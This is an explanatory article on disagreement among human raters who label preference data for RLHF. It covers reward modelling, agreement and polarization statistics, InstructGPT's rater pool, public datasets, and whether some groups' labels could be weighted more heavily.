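# Disagreement among human preference raters, and whether some groups' labels can be given more weight

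## Preference labels and the question of whose count

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which is called pre-training. They later adjust the model with human judgments. A rater (research papers also use "annotator", "labeler" or "evaluator") reads two or more candidate responses to the same prompt and records which one is better. That record is a preference label, and the people whose labels enter a dataset are its rater pool.

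Raters often disagree. One may have misread the prompt, or the two responses may be about equally good, but sometimes people want different things from a model. The usual training method treats all these cases alike and merges the labels into a single score for each response, so a group of raters that contributes more labels has more influence on the score. But the pool of raters may not resemble the target population, the people whose values the developer wants the model to reflect. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) describes typical rater pools as convenience samples that over-represent some demographic groups and under-represent others. Developers could try to correct this by giving some groups' labels more weight. Whether that would work depends partly on facts about the disagreement and partly on what the labels are for.

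### From labels to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that raters prefer. Its best-known early application is InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI released in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in three steps. Raters first wrote example answers, which the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate. Raters then ranked several responses to each prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses earned higher scores.

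Labels record choices and the reward model produces scores, so the second step needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here *r* is the score and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means A wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. If a share *p* of raters prefers A, the matching gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

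To fit the scores, researchers minimize a loss, a number that is large when the reward model predicts the labels badly:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{-})\big)$$

For each of the *N* labels, *x* is the prompt, *y*⁺ is the response the rater preferred, and *y*⁻ is the one the rater rejected. θ is the set of adjustable parameters in the reward model. A label to which the model gives a 90% probability adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one to which it gives 10% adds about 2.3. When raters disagree about the same pair, no set of scores can make every term small. If the model can score each response freely, the loss is then lowest when the predicted probability that a response is preferred equals the share of labels that prefer it. By default, the labels are pooled, so each has the same weight in the sum, whoever gave it.

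The third step uses the scores to change the language model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model it started from, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the probabilities of the first have moved from those of the second. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on. Its strength, β, turns out to matter a good deal for disagreement: the smaller it is, the harder training pushes towards whichever response has the higher score.

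Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. DPO still relies on an assumption like Bradley–Terry's about how people choose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that it therefore inherits the same aggregation problem and provides no theory of whose preferences count.

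Both methods remain in use. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes DPO as a standard alternative for models whose weights anyone can download. Less is known about how the leading companies now collect labels. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human labels and labels from other AI systems. For some tasks, such as mathematics with a checkable answer, developers can generate the labels automatically, so the question of whose taste counts hardly arises. For other tasks, outsiders have little information. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

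### What OpenAI did in 2022

The InstructGPT paper describes its raters in unusual detail, which is one reason people still cite it. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Candidates took a screening test that compared their judgments with the researchers' on flagging sensitive content and ranking responses, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic criteria, so it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech for, and considered their answers when hiring.

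Nineteen of the contractors later answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues say that the group does not represent everyone who will use the models or be affected by them. They add that the training was also shaped by the preferences of the researchers who wrote the labeling instructions and the customers whose prompts made up most of the comparison data.

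OpenAI had raters rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points, so a second rater would have given the opposite label more than a quarter of the time. Researchers on an earlier OpenAI summarization project had agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so this disagreement is not a sign of carelessness. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons. A comparison on which 54 people in 100 would choose A can therefore look exactly like one on which 95 would.

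Ouyang and colleagues doubted that the average preference was the right target on contested material, even though raters outside the training pool had liked the models about as much as those inside it did. They suggested that developers might want the labels of raters from a minority group to be "weighted more heavily" for text that disproportionately affects that group. OpenAI's companion post, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), says more firmly that the group's preferences "should be" weighted more heavily. It adds that the company was studying disagreements between raters so that it could condition its models on the values of more specific populations.

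Neither text proposes a size for the weight or reports a trial of it. The survey could not have supported a trial because it was anonymous. It could show roughly who was in the pool, but not which labels came from which group. To weight labels by group, a developer has to record the rater's group with each label from the start.

### An example with 100 raters

In a hypothetical case, 100 raters compare responses A and B to one prompt. Eighty belong to a majority group, and 65% of them prefer A. The other 20 belong to a minority group, and 10% of them do.

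| Raters | Number | Prefer A | Prefer B | Reward gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group alone | 80 | 52 | 28 | +0.62 |
| Minority group alone | 20 | 2 | 18 | −2.20 |
| Everyone, pooled | 100 | 54 | 46 | +0.16 |

A wins 54 to 46 in the pooled labels. The score gap that best fits those labels is ln(54/46), or about 0.16, in A's favor. A reward model fitted to the minority's labels alone would favor B by a wide margin. The pooled scores don't show this, because a 54 to 46 split within a single uniform group would produce the same 0.16 gap.

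Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information "hidden context", which they define as anything that affects the labels but is not part of the reward model's input. In their example, which is close to the case above, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, perhaps 80% of whom come from high-income families. Most of the customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but students who need the grant may miss information that would have shown them how to afford college.

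A narrow pooled win offers the losing side little protection, because later optimization can enlarge it. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) works out where training would end if it reached the exact optimum of the objective above. With two responses, the odds between them in the finished model equal their odds in the starting model multiplied by (*p* / (1 − *p*)) raised to the power 1/β. If the starting model was equally likely to give either response, a split of 54 to 46 in A's favor becomes about 83 to 17 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.02, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT, A would appear more than 99.9% of the time. Real training runs do not reach the exact optimum, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Still, Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1,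 which is low enough for the effect to be large.

Some developers discard the margin even earlier. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), many prominent projects collect several labels per comparison, keep only the majority's choice and treat the rest as noise. In the example, the 54 to 46 split would enter training as a plain win for A.

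Whether this is a fault depends on what the 46 labels represent. If they are mistakes, overweighting the majority's answer is right, for the same reason that people average repeated measurements. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that some overweighting can help in this case. They note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and that researchers attribute much of the variation to random error. But if the 46 labels express settled preferences, the same procedure resolves a dispute between people almost completely in favor of one side.

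When there are more than two responses to rank, pooling labels amounts to a known voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited labels and a reward model that can give any response any score, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers a response to the alternatives. Halpern and colleagues explain that this rule tends to favor responses that nearly everybody finds acceptable over ones that some people love and others hate. That may well be a sensible way to choose, but other rules exist, and developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model to pooled labels adopt this one even if they don't intend to.

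### Four views, and what would settle between them

People who disagree about weighting often disagree first about what a rater is doing. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to look at, in which case a label that departs from the designers' view is an error. They may supply evidence about some fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority over the model as representatives of the public. Coyne argues that when a majority and a minority have sharply different preferences, a developer who wants only to extend its own judgment is unlikely to have a reason to adjust for group membership, while one who treats labels as evidence or as an exercise of authority may have one. OpenAI's screening test, which compared raters' labels with the researchers'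 labels, fits the first role, though the company's remark about minority groups fits the other two better.

The literature contains four views on how to combine the labels. Pooling counts every label equally and accepts the 54 to 46 split. Population weighting adjusts each group's influence to match its share of the target population, as Sana and colleagues do with a method borrowed from the selection of citizens' assemblies. Advocates of extra weight would give a group more than its population share if the text particularly affects that group or the other raters routinely outvote it. Individual modelling learns each rater's preferences rather than each group's. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), for instance, describes a technique that fits a few shared scoring functions and a personal mixture of them for every rater.

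As a matter of programming, weighting is easy. One multiplies each label's term in the loss by a number, the group weight, and trains as before; because the pooled gap in the example is so small, a moderate increase in the minority's weight would be enough to reverse it. The harder part is whether the reversal would mean anything, and that breaks down into several questions:

- Can anyone measure the difference between the groups? The example simply stipulates 65% and 10%, whereas a developer with one label per comparison has to estimate such figures from scattered data.
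- Is the difference stable? If the same raters would answer differently next week, a larger weight multiplies their noise along with their preferences.
- Does the disagreement follow group lines? Even in an example built to have a sharp divide, 28 of the 46 people who prefer B belong to the majority group, and extra weight for the minority represents them only by accident.
- Does weighting alter the finished model? A change in the loss has to survive the fitting of the reward model and the optimization against it before a user could notice any difference.
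- Who chooses the weights? Someone has to decide which groups count as groups, and by how much to multiply their labels, and in a close case that decision picks the winner.

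## How disagreement is measured

Weighting labels by group is useful only if the groups differ, and a developer has to establish that from the labels. Older measures summarize how often raters agree, regardless of who they are. Newer ones compare raters inside a group with those outside it. Two measures can give opposite impressions of the same labels, so a reported figure means little without its formula.

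### Percent agreement

Percent agreement is the share of rater pairs who gave the same label to the same comparison. If a share *p* of a large pool prefers response A, two raters drawn at random agree with probability

$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

When raters split 90 to 10, two raters picked at random agree 82% of the time. With the 54 to 46 split among the 100 hypothetical raters in the previous section, they agree about 50% of the time, the same as if they had chosen by tossing coins.

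An average over many comparisons doesn't show how the disagreement is spread. OpenAI's figure of 72.6% agreement among the InstructGPT raters would arise if the pool split 84 to 16 on every comparison, or if the raters were unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly divided on the other 55%. The two cases call for different remedies, because the first involves a steady minority of raters and the second a set of contested prompts.

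Some researchers report the share of comparisons on which any raters disagree, but this share grows with the number of raters. If 84% of raters would prefer one response and 16% the other on every comparison, two raters would disagree on 27% of comparisons, three on 40% and four on 50%. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two public datasets, MultiPref (four raters per comparison) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). They called a comparison diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, excluding cases where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. When they counted only comparisons where each response had a rater who significantly preferred it, the order reversed, with 11% in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

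### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who label at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts that amount:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement between two raters, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If chance agreement on A-or-B choices is 50%, OpenAI's 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.45.

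Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters check 100 conversations for safety, each calls 90 of them safe, and they agree on 86. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is only 0.22, about half the InstructGPT value despite the higher raw agreement. Kappa is low here because the raters both flagged only 3 of the 17 conversations that either of them flagged. But kappa also depends on how many unsafe conversations the researchers included, so comparing it between datasets can be misleading.

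For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a weighted version that penalizes large gaps more than small ones:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

*O* is the observed share of cases in which one rater gives *i* and the other gives *j*, and *E* is the share expected by chance. The gap between ratings is squared, so a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1.

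*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which describes a dataset built at NVIDIA, shows how much the collection procedure affects measured agreement. Kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 at first. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines, kept only the three most similar ratings of up to five per response, and removed raters whom the vendor distrusted or who consistently had low agreement with others. It reached 0.791 after they discarded responses on which the remaining ratings still differed by more than two points. In total, they excluded about half of the annotations.

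Some of that improvement is surely real, because the guidelines had been unclear about matters such as whether earlier turns of a conversation count towards coherence. But the other steps select for agreement directly, and a rater with a settled minority view fails such a test just as a careless one does. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that differences can come from individual preference as well as misunderstanding. When Zhang and colleagues put the high-disagreement examples back and compared the preferences implied by the ratings, they found a weighted kappa of 0.389; for MultiPref it was 0.268. A high published kappa may therefore be a poor sign for anyone studying minority preferences, because the labels that show those preferences may have been removed.

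Kappa compares two raters at a time. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters and copes with missing labels, which suits datasets where each person judges only some of the items:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between raters who judged the same item. *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned to the items at random. Suppose three raters judge five conversations. All three answer "safe" on two conversations and "unsafe" on one. On the fourth, two answer "safe" and one answers "unsafe", and on the fifth, one answers "safe" and two answer "unsafe". Each conversation has three pairs of raters, and four of the 15 pairs disagree, so *D*ₒ is 0.27. With nine "safe" labels and six "unsafe" ones, *D*ₑ is 0.51, and alpha is 0.48.

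Neither statistic distinguishes scattered disagreement from disagreement between groups. If 100 raters toss a coin for every comparison, pairs of raters agree 50% of the time on average. If another 100 form two blocs of 50, unanimous within each bloc and always opposed to the other, pairs agree 49.5% of the time. Alpha is close to zero in both pools. Yet giving one bloc more weight would decide every comparison in the second pool, while weighting by group would be pointless in the first. Kappas for individual pairs of raters would reveal the blocs, because they would be +1 within a bloc and about −1 across blocs, but averaging them over the whole pool hides this pattern.

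### Full rankings

When raters put several responses in order, as OpenAI's did, Kendall's tau compares two orderings:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

*C* is the number of response pairs that both raters put in the same order, *D* is the number they put in opposite orders, and *n* is the number of responses. Four responses make six pairs. If one rater ranks them A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D, they agree on five pairs and differ on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Without ties, tau is the pairwise agreement rate rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

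The order A, B, D, C also has a tau of 0.67 with the first ranking, but here the raters agree on the best response and differ only about the worst. A dispute about first place matters far more if training will push a model towards the top-scoring response. Short rankings can also produce high values by chance. Four of the 24 possible orders of four responses have a tau of 0.67 or more with any given ranking, so two people ranking at random would agree at least that closely one time in six.

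### Polarization

Raters who spread evenly across a five-point scale disagree a great deal, but they do not form camps. The normalized distance from unimodality (nDFU) is a measure of camps. It starts from a histogram of the ratings and looks for a second peak:

$$\text{nDFU} = \frac{1}{f_m} \max_{i \neq m} \begin{cases} f_i - f_{i-1} & \text{if } i > m \\ f_i - f_{i+1} & \text{if } i < m \end{cases}$$

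In the nDFU formula, *f* is the share of raters who chose each point on the scale, and *m* is the most popular point. If a histogram has a single peak, its bars never rise as you move away from that peak. nDFU takes the largest rise from one bar to the next, moving away from the main peak, and divides it by the height of that peak. A value near 0 means the raters form one camp, and a value near 1 means they form at least two of similar size. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) cites earlier work in which nDFU matched human judgments of disagreement better than the established agreement statistics did.

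Suppose 20 raters give ratings from 1 to 5, with counts of 8, 3, 1, 2 and 6. The largest rise is from 2 to 6, so nDFU is 4/8, or 0.5. If the counts are instead 8, 0, 2, 4 and 6, the two ends have the same counts as before, but the second peak rises in steps of two, so nDFU is only 0.25. nDFU therefore depends on the steepness of the second peak as well as its size.

nDFU has two more serious limits for preference labels. First, it needs a scale, or at least choices with degrees such as "slightly better" and "clearly better". With only two options, the other bar can never rise above the main peak, so a simple choice between A and B shows no polarization by this measure, however the raters divide. Second, it needs a fair number of raters. Three people who answer 1, 3 and 5 produce an nDFU of 1, the maximum, which may reflect three camps or just chance.

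### Agreement inside and outside a group

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, bring the raters' identities into the calculation. For each group they compute how far its members agree with one another and how far they agree with everyone else, and divide the one by the other:

$$\text{GAI} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement between the group and other raters}}$$

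The group association index compares how much a group's members agree with one another and how much they agree with outsiders. At 1, the two are equal, and the group label carries no information about agreement. Above 1, members agree more with one another than with outsiders. Below 1, they agree more with outsiders, which suggests that the grouping combines people who differ.

The framework accepts various agreement measures, including plain percent agreement, which is used here for the 100 hypothetical raters. In the minority group, 2 people prefer A and 18 prefer B, so 81% of the pairs within it agree. A minority member and a majority member agree 38% of the time, so the minority's index is 0.81/0.38, or 2.1. The majority splits 52 to 28, which gives it 54% agreement within the group and an index of 1.4. Neither index can be inferred from the pooled agreement of about 50%.

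In their main results, Prabhakaran and colleagues measure agreement within groups with Krippendorff's alpha and agreement between groups with a cross-group version of it. Much of their evidence comes from DICES, a Google collection of safety ratings described in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). In one part of DICES, Latine raters had an alpha of 0.215 among themselves and 0.189 with others, giving an index of 1.14.

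To judge whether such a ratio could be due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters, keep each person's labels together, and recompute the index many times. A result counts as significant if few of the shuffled pools produce one as extreme. The usual tests would be misleading here because they treat every label as an independent observation. After quality checks, that part of DICES contains 36,400 ratings from only 104 people, and the number of people limits what anyone can conclude about groups. At the usual threshold, about one in twenty tests of groups that don't differ will still come out significant, so the researchers mark which results survive a correction for multiple testing.

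A ratio can be large because its denominator is small. In a second dataset, of ratings for offensive social-media posts, raters over 50 from what Prabhakaran and colleagues call the Sinosphere had an index of 2.2, but they agreed little even with one another. Their alpha was 0.137 among themselves and 0.061 with other raters. The two alphas are more useful than their ratio for deciding how much weight to give a group, since a badly divided group gives a developer no clear preference to amplify.

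The level of agreement found also depends on the measure used. In DICES, alpha was around 0.2 for most groups, while measures such as the share of raters who gave the most popular answer were much higher. Prabhakaran and colleagues suspect that alpha may overcorrect for the fact that "safe" answers outnumbered "unsafe" ones by about two to one. They also note that researchers have no settled way of interpreting alpha values.

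### Separating raters, items and groups

Mixed-effects regression, also called multilevel modelling, divides the variation in a set of ratings among its possible sources. A simple version for the rating that person *j* gives to item *i* is

$$y_{ij} = \mu + v_i + u_j + \beta_{g(j)} + w_{i,g(j)} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where μ is the overall average, *v* is the quality of the item, *u* is the general leniency of the rater, and β is the average leniency of the rater's group *g*. The term *w* captures a group's particular reaction to a particular item, and ε is whatever remains. The model treats the rater and item terms as draws from bell-shaped distributions and estimates how wide each distribution is. If *u* varies widely and β and *w* barely vary, people differ but their groups do not.

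This structure limits how much a few labels can affect the estimate of a rater's leniency. Suppose the standard deviation is half a point for individual leniency and one point for the leftover variation. The model then multiplies a rater's observed departure from the average by *n*/(*n* + 4), where *n* is the number of ratings that person gave. A rater who is one point more generous than average gets an estimate of 0.5 points after 4 ratings and 0.9 after 36. Statisticians call this partial pooling. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison in which partial pooling best balanced fitting individual raters with generalizing to new data.

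In preference data, which response is labeled A is arbitrary, so it would mean nothing if one group chose A more often over a whole dataset. To compare groups, the researcher has to recode the choices by some property, such as whether the rater picked the longer or more cautious response, or look at the group-by-item term *w*. That term is hard to estimate when only a few members of each group saw each item.

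A more basic limit is that ε includes both mistakes and firm opinions about a particular response. When a rater disagrees with their group on one comparison, the model cannot separate these two causes unless the rater judges the comparison again.

Published work on preference data often uses simpler models. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used an ordinary regression, with standard errors clustered by participant, to test whether identity predicts the topics people raise with a chatbot. Clustering widens the margins of error to allow for several observations from one person, but it does not estimate how much people vary. In another regression, response features such as length, formatting and refusals explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Kirk and colleagues suggest that later studies include separate effects for participants, models and conversations.

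### Comparing a group with random groups

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos combine polarization with group membership in a measure they call apunim. They introduce it with a simulated case in which men and women rate how toxic a misogynistic comment is. Polarization, measured by nDFU, is 0.62 among all the raters, 0.10 among the women and 0.37 among the men. The drop when raters are separated by gender suggests that gender accounts for part of the polarization. The polarization that remains among the men may mean that some subgroup of them sees the comment differently from the rest.

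Apunim compares each group's polarization with that of random groups of the same size. If 80 men and 20 women rated a comment, the procedure repeatedly splits the same 100 people at random into groups of 80 and 20 and records the average polarization within those groups. If a real group is much less polarized than random groups of its size, its members have something in common. Comparing the women's figure directly with the men's would miss cases where each group agrees internally but the two hold opposite opinions, because both figures would be low and the difference between them small.

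Averaged over the comments in a dataset, the published formula is

$$\text{apunim}(g) = \frac{P_{\text{group}}(g) - P_{\text{random}}}{1 - P_{\text{random}}}$$

where *P* stands for average nDFU. The formula conflicts with the paper's account of how to read it. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos interpret a positive value as a sign that the group disagrees with other raters, and a negative one as a sign that its members disagree among themselves. But a unified group has a lower *P* than random groups do, so the formula as printed makes its value negative. If random groups in the simulated case averaged 0.6, the women would score (0.10 − 0.6)/0.4 = −1.25, which also falls outside the stated range of −1 to 1. Swapping the two terms in the numerator would fix the sign though not the range. The idea behind the measure is sound, but until someone settles the convention, the paper's conclusion that gender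 and race contribute to polarization is safer than its reading of any single group's value.

The averaging has to happen after polarization is calculated for each comment. Merging the ratings first gives more data per group, which is useful when each comment has only five raters, but it can erase the pattern. Suppose ten women give one comment a 5 and ten men give it a 1, and on a second comment they do the reverse. On each comment, the whole pool has an nDFU of 1 and each gender has 0, so gender explains all of the polarization. After merging, each gender has ten 5s and ten 1s. Both groups now have an nDFU of 1, the same as the pool, so gender seems to explain none of it. The same cancellation affects preference labels if, for example, a group favors the franker answer on medical prompts and the gentler one on personal prompts.

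For each comment, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos searched for a group of at least three raters, of any composition, that was free of polarization. In two datasets with about five raters per comment, they found no such group for some comments. They suggest that the group that would explain the polarization may have had no members among those few raters. Some of the polarization may also be due to chance, because three scattered ratings easily produce a high nDFU.

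### How many raters it takes

A developer who wants to know whether two groups differ on one particular comparison faces a standard calculation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

raters, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of each group that prefer A. For a 20-point gap, 60% against 40%, that comes to 95 per group. A 10-point gap needs about 390. The 55-point gap in the hypothetical example would need only about 9, but the example was built to be stark.

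More raters are needed when one group is small. If the minority makes up a fifth of the pool and the developer does not recruit extra minority raters, detecting the 20-point gap on a single comparison takes about 295 raters, 59 of them from the minority, whereas OpenAI paid for one label on most of its comparisons.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos conclude that 20 raters per item are enough to measure polarization. They drew 30 random samples of raters at each of several sample sizes and recorded how much their polarization figures varied. As the samples grew, the variation fell quickly at first, but only slightly after 20 raters.

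Both numbers can be right, because they apply to different tasks. With ten raters from each group, the gap measured on one comparison has a standard error of about 22 points, so a true gap of 20 points can't be distinguished from chance. Over 400 comparisons, the standard error of the average gap falls to about 1 point, provided the gap runs in a consistent direction and the errors are independent. If the direction varies from item to item, a researcher has to average the absolute sizes of the gaps, and chance alone then produces an apparent difference. Two groups of ten drawn from the same evenly divided population differ by about 18 points on a typical comparison. Random groups of the same size show the same spurious difference, so they make a good baseline.

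Twenty raters per item can be enough to show a pattern across a dataset, such as that labels tend to divide between women and men. That may justify looking into applying one weight to all of a group's labels. It does not show which comparisons the groups disagree on, and Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos say their method works only at the dataset level. A developer who wants to give a group extra weight only on text that affects it would need many more raters per item for that text.

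The figure of 20 is also based on narrow evidence. The researchers know of no other dataset besides DICES with large numbers of raters per item, and they say they cannot tell whether the result generalizes. The result concerns ratings of harmful speech, not choices between helpful responses. Adding more items also does not make up for having too few people. If the same ten women label all 400 comparisons, the average is a very precise measure of their preferences but a very poor measure of the preferences of women in general.

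Kirk and colleagues ranked 21 language models by participants' ratings. They then repeatedly drew samples of 100 people and recomputed the ranking for each one. The samples differed enough that collective preference was spread fairly evenly across the top ten models.

### What the main datasets permit

Few public datasets combine many raters per item, recorded demographics and actual choices between responses.

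| Dataset | Raters per item | Demographics recorded | Kind of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 | Education | Choice, with strength and ties |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 | None reported by rater; all based in the US | Ratings on five-point scales |
| DICES-990 | 60 to 70 | Country, gender, age, race or ethnicity | Safety ratings |
| DICES-350 | 123 (104 after quality checks) | Gender, age, race or ethnicity | Safety ratings |
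| PRISM | 1 | Ten characteristics, including age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education and country | Ratings from 1 to 100 |
| Community Alignment | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Age, gender, ethnicity, country | Choice among four responses |

MultiPref, which has the kind of labels that RLHF uses, contains 10,461 comparisons, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Each has labels from two experts, who hold a graduate degree in the relevant field, and two ordinary crowdworkers. Researchers can therefore compare experts with non-experts over the whole dataset, but not on any one item. *ResponseRank* reports 227 raters, while Zhang and colleagues report 189. About 26% of the labels in the version that *ResponseRank* uses are ties, so any agreement figure depends on whether the researcher drops ties or counts them as a third option.

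HelpSteer2 drew on about 1,000 raters, who scored each response separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Zhang and colleagues turned the difference between two responses' helpfulness scores into a preference. Xu and Jurgens caution that ratings and direct choices capture related but different judgments, and that finer scales tend to increase measured disagreement.

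DICES, the best resource for group comparisons, has two parts. DICES-990 has 173 raters from India and the United States, each of whom saw only some of its 990 conversations. DICES-350 has 123 American raters who all judged the same 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues recruited these 123 aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age and race or ethnicity, then excluded 19 of them for poor work, such as suspiciously fast answers or the same label for every conversation. Those criteria are less likely to remove sincere dissenters than a rule based on agreement with other raters. The counts in Aroyo and colleagues are the ones to rely on when comparing papers, because Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos swap the two parts' figures.

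Even with 104 raters, estimates for a single conversation have wide margins of error. By the formula above, a gap between the 57 women and 47 men would have to be about 27 points to be detectable at the usual power. A gap between the 22 Latine raters and everyone else would have to be about 32 points. The labels also record judgments of safety, which don't establish whether a rater would have preferred another reply. Each person answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar matters, and a single "yes" made the conversation unsafe overall, so two raters can agree that it is unsafe for unrelated reasons.

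PRISM has the most detailed information about its participants, but almost no two of them rated the same items. Its 1,500 participants wrote their own prompts, received up to four responses from different models, and rated each response on a slider without seeing the number. The prompts show what people with different backgrounds want to discuss, but agreement can't be calculated for individual items. Kirk and colleagues partly got around this by finding clusters of nearly identical prompts, such as one on whether God exists, with contributions from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. They report that differences between people persisted within such clusters. The scores are also hard to compare, because one person's 60 may be another's 80. Converting each person's scores into a ranking removes that problem but loses the strength of the preference.

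For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected the Community Alignment dataset in five countries. It comes closest to combining overlap among raters with their demographics and choices. They also had the model write candidate responses that reflect different values, because raters can only reveal disagreements about answers they see.

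## The case for counting every label equally

Most preference datasets lack the repeated labels and demographic records needed to compare groups. A developer who counts every label equally needs neither and can use all the data, including labels from raters who would rather not state their religion or ethnicity. Nobody has to decide which groups' labels should get more weight, or how much more, so nobody can choose weights to get the result they want.

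Equal weights also give the most precision for a given number of labels, as long as the labels are about equally noisy. If a developer gives the 20 minority raters in the earlier example four times the weight, the 100 labels the developer paid for are only as precise as 64 equally weighted ones. This number, the effective sample size, is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, or 160²/400. If much of the disagreement is noise, which a later section examines, the reweighting is not worth the lost precision.

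### Two tests on other raters

The best-known evidence for pooling comes from InstructGPT. To test whether the model had learned only the preferences of the raters who trained it, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second set of raters from the same vendors. These raters had supplied no training data and taken no screening test, but they preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the training raters did. In the main evaluation, raters chose the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons (±3 points), and in 71% (±4 points) when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt.

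In the other test, the researchers split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on the labels of four groups, and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the group left out. Training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicted a new rater's choice almost as well as another rater's label would have.

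This is good evidence that pooled labels don't just capture the quirks of a few individuals, but much weaker evidence about the wider public. With about 40 raters, each left-out group had only about eight people. They had passed the same screening test as the others, worked from the same instructions and could ask the researchers about hard cases in the same chat room. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The second set of raters had not been screened, which makes their results somewhat stronger evidence, but they came from the same vendors. Their comparison was also easier to agree on, because GPT-3 was worse at following instructions and people with very different values can agree that a model should do what the user asked.

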